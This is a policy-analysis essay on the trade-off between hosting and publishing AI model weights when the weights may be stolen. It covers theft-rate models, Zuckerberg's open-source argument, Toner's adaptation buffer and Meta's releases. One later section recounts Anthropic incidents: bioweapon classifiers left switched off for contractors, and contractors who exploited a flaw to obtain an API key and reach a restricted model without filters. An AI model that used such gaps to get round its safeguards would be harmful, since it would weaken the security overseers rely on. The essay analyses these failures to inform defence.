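Few papers model the choice between hosting an AI model and publishing it when the weights might escape. Mladenovic et al. (2026) use game theory to study the related question of why companies publish their models during a race to develop AI. Commey's analysis, the closest to the calculation here, compares four policies: keeping control of the AI model, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with few restrictions.

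Commey also uses constant rates, but each one covers every way of getting a good enough substitute, including theft, leaks, distillation and rival releases. The illustrative rate for sophisticated adversaries is 0.95 a year, so they wait just over a year on average. The share of the future in which they have a substitute, even though the developer restricts its own model, is

λ / (λ + ρ)

where ρ is a discount rate of 0.35 a year that gives later years less weight. This has the same form as the random catch-up formula, but the result is 73%, far above any discount in the tables here. The two numbers answer different questions. Commey's share includes all the time after rivals have caught up, when hosting would have had little left to protect even with perfect security.

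Commey also derives a break-even rate for how fast sophisticated adversaries get substitutes, above which publishing is better than control. This rate doesn't always exist. If casual misuse is severe enough, control is better however fast these adversaries get substitutes, and if openness is valuable enough, publishing is better even if they never get any.

Commey ran the model on 2,048 combinations of 13 of its inputs to see which mattered. Control was the best policy in 25% of cases when adversaries' substitution was in the slowest quarter of its range, and in 13% when it was in the fastest. Raising the benefits of openness from the bottom to the top of their range had a larger effect, reducing control's share of cases from 32% to 7%. Casual misuse had the largest effect, raising that share from 3% to 38%. In Commey's model, as in the break-even table, the choice depends at least as much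 on what openness is worth and how many people would misuse it as on how often weights escape.

These percentages depend on assumed inputs, so they are not probabilities that control is the right policy. When Commey widened the input ranges, control's overall share of wins rose from 8% to 32%. Commey's model also leaves out shocks that hit several actors at once, such as one leak that gives everybody the AI model on the same day.

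Landolt and colleagues find that giving defenders the model first is better than either publishing it at once or withholding it from everyone. But they assume the attacker can't get a withheld model, and their estimates of what AI can do for each side come from a panel of language models. Commey finds that giving defenders the model first is narrowly best with the baseline inputs, but it is best in 31% of the 2,048 combinations, against 44% for publishing at once with safeguards.

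Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender finishes using the model before an attacker gets one and before the head start ends. If defenders need about five months on average, as Commey assumes, and get a two-month head start, like the one Anthropic gave in 2026, the chance is 34.1% with no escapes and 33.6% with 0.17 escapes a year. Doubling the defenders' speed would raise it to 56%, so over such a short period their speed matters far more than the ordinary risk of theft. However, the formula doesn't include leaks by the defenders who receive the model. This is a serious omission if they receive the weights themselves, since LLaMA and Miqu both escaped through people whom the developer had trusted with a copy.

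## Does the discount undo the case for hosting?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known argument that the risk of theft undoes the case for hosting. In a July 2024 letter, he defended open-source AI, by which he mostly meant models with published weights. Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that America's adversaries are great at espionage, that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy", and that most technology companies were far from making such theft difficult. He argued that if China gets the models anyway, keeping them closed mostly hurts American allies and smaller organizations. Fudzilla's *Zuckerberg* (2024) quotes the part of the letter where he expected a world of only closed models to favor "a small number of big companies plus our geopolitical adversaries".

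His claims about security have held up fairly well. Two and a half years later, the best-known developers are still at or just below SL3, which isn't meant to stop even a standard state operation. Whether the weights fit on a thumb drive matters little, because the hard part of stealing them is reaching the file and getting it out unnoticed. No state has yet been confirmed to have stolen a leading model, so the claim that states will do so is still a forecast.

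That same month, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published an essay favoring tighter control. Pablo Chavez, who used to run public policy at Google Cloud, read the two pieces as a debate and asked whether anyone can prevent AI espionage. The first half of Zuckerberg's argument depends on the answer, and the second half depends on who "everyone else" is. Keeping a model closed denies its weights to universities and startups, but also to criminals and small groups that want a biological weapon, few of whom could steal the weights themselves.

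### What Meta does now

Zuckerberg became more cautious a year later. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". His August 2026 Meta essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, is closer to his earlier position. In it, he asks whether a few institutions will control superintelligence and proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety".

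Meta's releases are a compromise between these views. When it launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, it wouldn't say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). On October 12 it announced its most capable models, which it offers through an API and a coding tool (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Three days later it published the weights of another model, with 816 billion parameters, which it says can run on two desktop computers (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

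Meta now gives away a strong model and hosts its best ones. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 letter. If hosting can't keep a model from China, hosting Muse Wonder mainly deprives the people Zuckerberg wanted to help. The simplest explanation is that Meta hosts its best models to sell subscriptions, so its behavior is weak evidence about whether hosting makes anyone safer.

### If a state steals every model

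Suppose theft is even worse than Zuckerberg claimed, and a state steals every leading model on the day its developer finishes it. Suppose the controls then do nothing to restrain any state. If restraining states makes up 30% of the value of hosting, as in the earlier split by attacker, the discount rises from 2.1% to 30.5%, including half a point for the small chance of a public leak. Hosting would still keep almost 70% of its value, because the state that stole the model has no reason to share its copy with criminals in other countries.

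This assumption is harsh, because the controls still work against other states after one state steals the weights. The answer depends heavily on how much of hosting's value comes from restraining states. If that share is 70%, the discount is about 70%. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore strong against anyone who values hosting mainly for keeping models from China, and much weaker against someone who worries about amateurs making viruses.

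His point about allies and smaller organizations concerns the benefits people lose when a developer doesn't publish a model's weights. With a discount of 30.5%, hosting is still worthwhile as long as those benefits are worth less than 69.5% of the harm that secure hosting would prevent. With perfect security, the limit would be 100%. Theft therefore strengthens his case for openness, but he would still have to show that the benefits are large.

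### What defenders can do with the delay

Hosting can also be useful when it only delays dangerous people's access to a model. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

She was answering people who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and adding safeguards. She agreed that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that somebody would try. But she objected that although training the best model gets more expensive every year, matching any given level of ability gets cheaper very quickly once somebody has reached it. A government can follow the most advanced models by watching a few enormous data centers, but to stop everyone from getting AI help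 with a smallpox attack, it would have to watch more and smaller computers each year, and eventually people's laptops.

A buffer can be longer than a model's controlled life, because it starts when people can clearly see an ability coming. Suppose they see it six months before the developer finishes the model, and open models catch up eight months after that, giving defenders 14 months. If the weights leak four months after completion, the controlled life is cut in half, but defenders still get 10 of their 14 months. This is a good reason to invest in forecasting what models will soon be able to do, which Toner recommends along with modest delays to open releases.

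Toner suggests using the time to help power companies and other critical services rework their security, and to build defensive software with the best available models. For biology, she suggests screening orders for dangerous materials, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner and working on broader vaccines. She offers these as examples, since she isn't an expert in either field.

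Supporters of permanent restrictions reasonably object that a single successful attack could kill millions of people, and that a society still adapting may cope badly with its first mistake. Others told Toner that defenders can use the newest models against attackers who have older ones. She thinks this works in some cases, but one of her readers pointed out that somebody still has to set up those defenses beforehand. Some supporters of open models draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that if nobody can stop the spread, nobody should try. Toner answers that this does nothing to reduce the danger.

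She also has doubts about her own proposal. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive at once, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The buffer would then end before anyone knew it had begun.

Eight months is not long for most of the measures on her list. A software company can fix a lot of flaws in that time, and a government can buy masks, but a universal flu vaccine will take far longer. The argument from delay is therefore stronger for hacking than for biology, unless open models turn out to lag much further behind in biology.

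The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* treats the buffer as mostly over. It argues that once strong models such as DeepSeek's can run on local hardware, nobody can detect people using them to develop weapons, and that safeguards modeled on nuclear inspections are no longer enough. This is true of the models people can already download, but not of abilities that only the newest hosted models have, which hosting can still protect.

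### Secret copies can spread

Both answers to Zuckerberg assume that a thief keeps the stolen copy secret. The NSA failed to keep its hacking tools secret, and a state that stole weights might also fail.

Attack methods already spread quickly from states to others. In November 2025 Anthropic described how a suspected state-backed group had used AI to run attacks with little human help. By September 2026 the company was seeing the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated, including people acting alone, and free tools reproduced much of it. Weights would probably spread more slowly, because a weights file has to come from someone who has it, while a method can be learned from a written description or invented independently.

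The table shows what happens if secret copies become public at a constant rate, taking one year on average. This is much faster than the 10% chance per year in the earlier example. All the figures use a controlled life of eight months.

| Assumption | Discount if restraining states is 30% of the value | Discount if it is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Middle rates, thieves keep copies secret | 2.1% | 4.0% |
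| Middle rates, copies become public after a year on average | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| A state steals every model at once and keeps it secret | 30.5% | 70.2% |
| A state steals every model at once, and copies become public after a year on average | 49.2% | 78.2% |

At the middle rates, the spread of stolen copies hardly matters, because a thief has to steal the model and then lose control of it, and there usually isn't time for both before open models catch up. The spread matters much more if every model is stolen at the start. Even then, hosting keeps about half of its value if most of that value comes from restraining non-state attackers.

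Onward spread matters more when the controlled life is longer. With 0.5 thefts a year and a controlled life of 18 months, it raises the discount for non-state attackers from 1.5% to about 12%. Developers whose models stay ahead for a long time therefore have the most reason to worry about a thief passing the weights on.

### Models that nobody would dare to publish

A developer that trusts its servers to keep weights secure may build a model it would never publish. If the weights escape, the damage is greater than if the developer had been more cautious about what it built. The discount doesn't account for this added damage because it is a percentage of the value of hosting.

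Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer that plans to publish its model removes the dangerous material from the training data, and the published model causes 10 units of expected harm. A developer that plans to host its model leaves the material in. That model would cause 400 units if published and 8 if hosted with perfect security, so the governance advantage is 392. A 5% discount reduces the advantage by 19.6 units, which raises the hosted model's expected harm to 27.6. By the usual measure, hosting has prevented 372.4 units of harm, but the hosted model is still expected to cause more harm than the model the first developer published.

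Some evidence suggests that developers behave this way. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because it was publishing the weights, which suggests that it puts less protection into the weights of models it hosts. Anthropic built Mythos Preview and then restricted it because of its hacking ability. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that policymakers should worry about losing control of such a model as well as its misuse.

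Anthropic has also built a model that it doesn't plan to release, known only as Model 2. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report disclosing the model, says that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a broader index, its lead equaled only about a month of progress. It isn't clear why Anthropic is withholding the model, but Zvi suggests that it may be specialized for internal work or too dangerous to release. A thief would get a model that defenders outside the company have never used. But a model without customers needs fewer copies and is easier to isolate.

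The worry depends on the assumption that developers would be more careful if they planned to publish the weights. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 even though the model can build complete exploits, so planning to publish doesn't reliably lead a developer to build something harmless. Competition would also push companies toward stronger models whether or not they published the weights. The worry is most convincing for biology, where hosting gives a developer a clear reason to keep dangerous material in the training data. A developer could deal with part of the worry by considering, before training a model, what would happen if the weights got out.

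### When the controls fail and the weights stay put

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed two failures that did not involve escaped weights. In one, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors chat with Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

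A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no flagged conversation reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admitted that someone who wanted to make a weapon could probably have got a job at one of those vendors, for instance testing the model's safeguards.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read those 62 transcripts and a random sample of 30 of the tests. They found a few conversations that might have had both good and bad uses, but no clear misuse.

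This is fairly reassuring, though it depends on one Claude model detecting what the filters would have caught. Anthropic concluded that other failures of this kind, still unknown to it, were now more likely. It also raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

In the other failure, a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, which they could use without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, contained the access within 90 minutes, and closed the route the same day. According to The Next Web, nobody took weights or reached customer data.

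This may be the incident reported that month, in which a group of users got into Mythos Preview through an outside vendor, but it isn't clear from the accounts. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that it found the model partly by using data stolen from Mercor.

These failures reduce the governance advantage itself, before the discount for escapes, and could easily matter more than leaks. Suppose one in a hundred of the people the biological filters are meant to stop could have got a job with one of the vendors. The gap would then have removed about 1% of the filters' value for the eleven months it lasted. At the middle rate, public leaks remove 0.66% over an eight-month controlled life. The one in a hundred is a guess, but it doesn't seem wildly high for a workforce of 50,000.

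Anthropic could do something about both failures, which is the big difference from an escape. It could turn the filters back on, cancel the key and search old conversations for signs of harm. None of these steps would have stopped contractors who had copied the weights.

But a developer can only end a failure it knows about. The route had been open for several weeks before those 90 minutes began, and the company learned of it from an outsider. The missing filters went unnoticed for longer than the middle estimate of a model's controlled life. If a model's lead lasted eight months, a fix after eleven months would come too late to protect much. Better monitoring would therefore help hosting more than an even faster response.

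### Uranium, viruses and weights

Governments have tried for decades to keep uranium and dangerous viruses out of the wrong hands, and they continue despite some thefts and accidents. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that controlling nuclear weapons has been enormously expensive, requiring inspectors, treaties and even military confrontation. Those controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck.

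A thief who copies a model's weights once has the whole model and can make unlimited copies, while the developer's file remains unchanged. By contrast, someone who steals a tenth of the uranium needed for a bomb has to steal that much nine more times, and could get caught each time. The owner can also weigh what is left and see that some is missing, and the police may be able to recover it.

Viruses are somewhere in between. A thief can grow more from a small sample, but needs a laboratory and some skill, and can't send the result to a million people over the internet.

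The middle rate for escapes of weights is about 85 times Klotz and Sylvester's yearly rate of undetected or unreported infections per laboratory. The comparison is rough because one number is a count and the other a judgment, and because most infected workers don't start an outbreak. Still, it would be strange to accept an escape rate like that for a virus that could cause a pandemic. It is easier to accept for weights because, unlike the escape of a virus, their loss matters less once equally good open models exist, often within a year.
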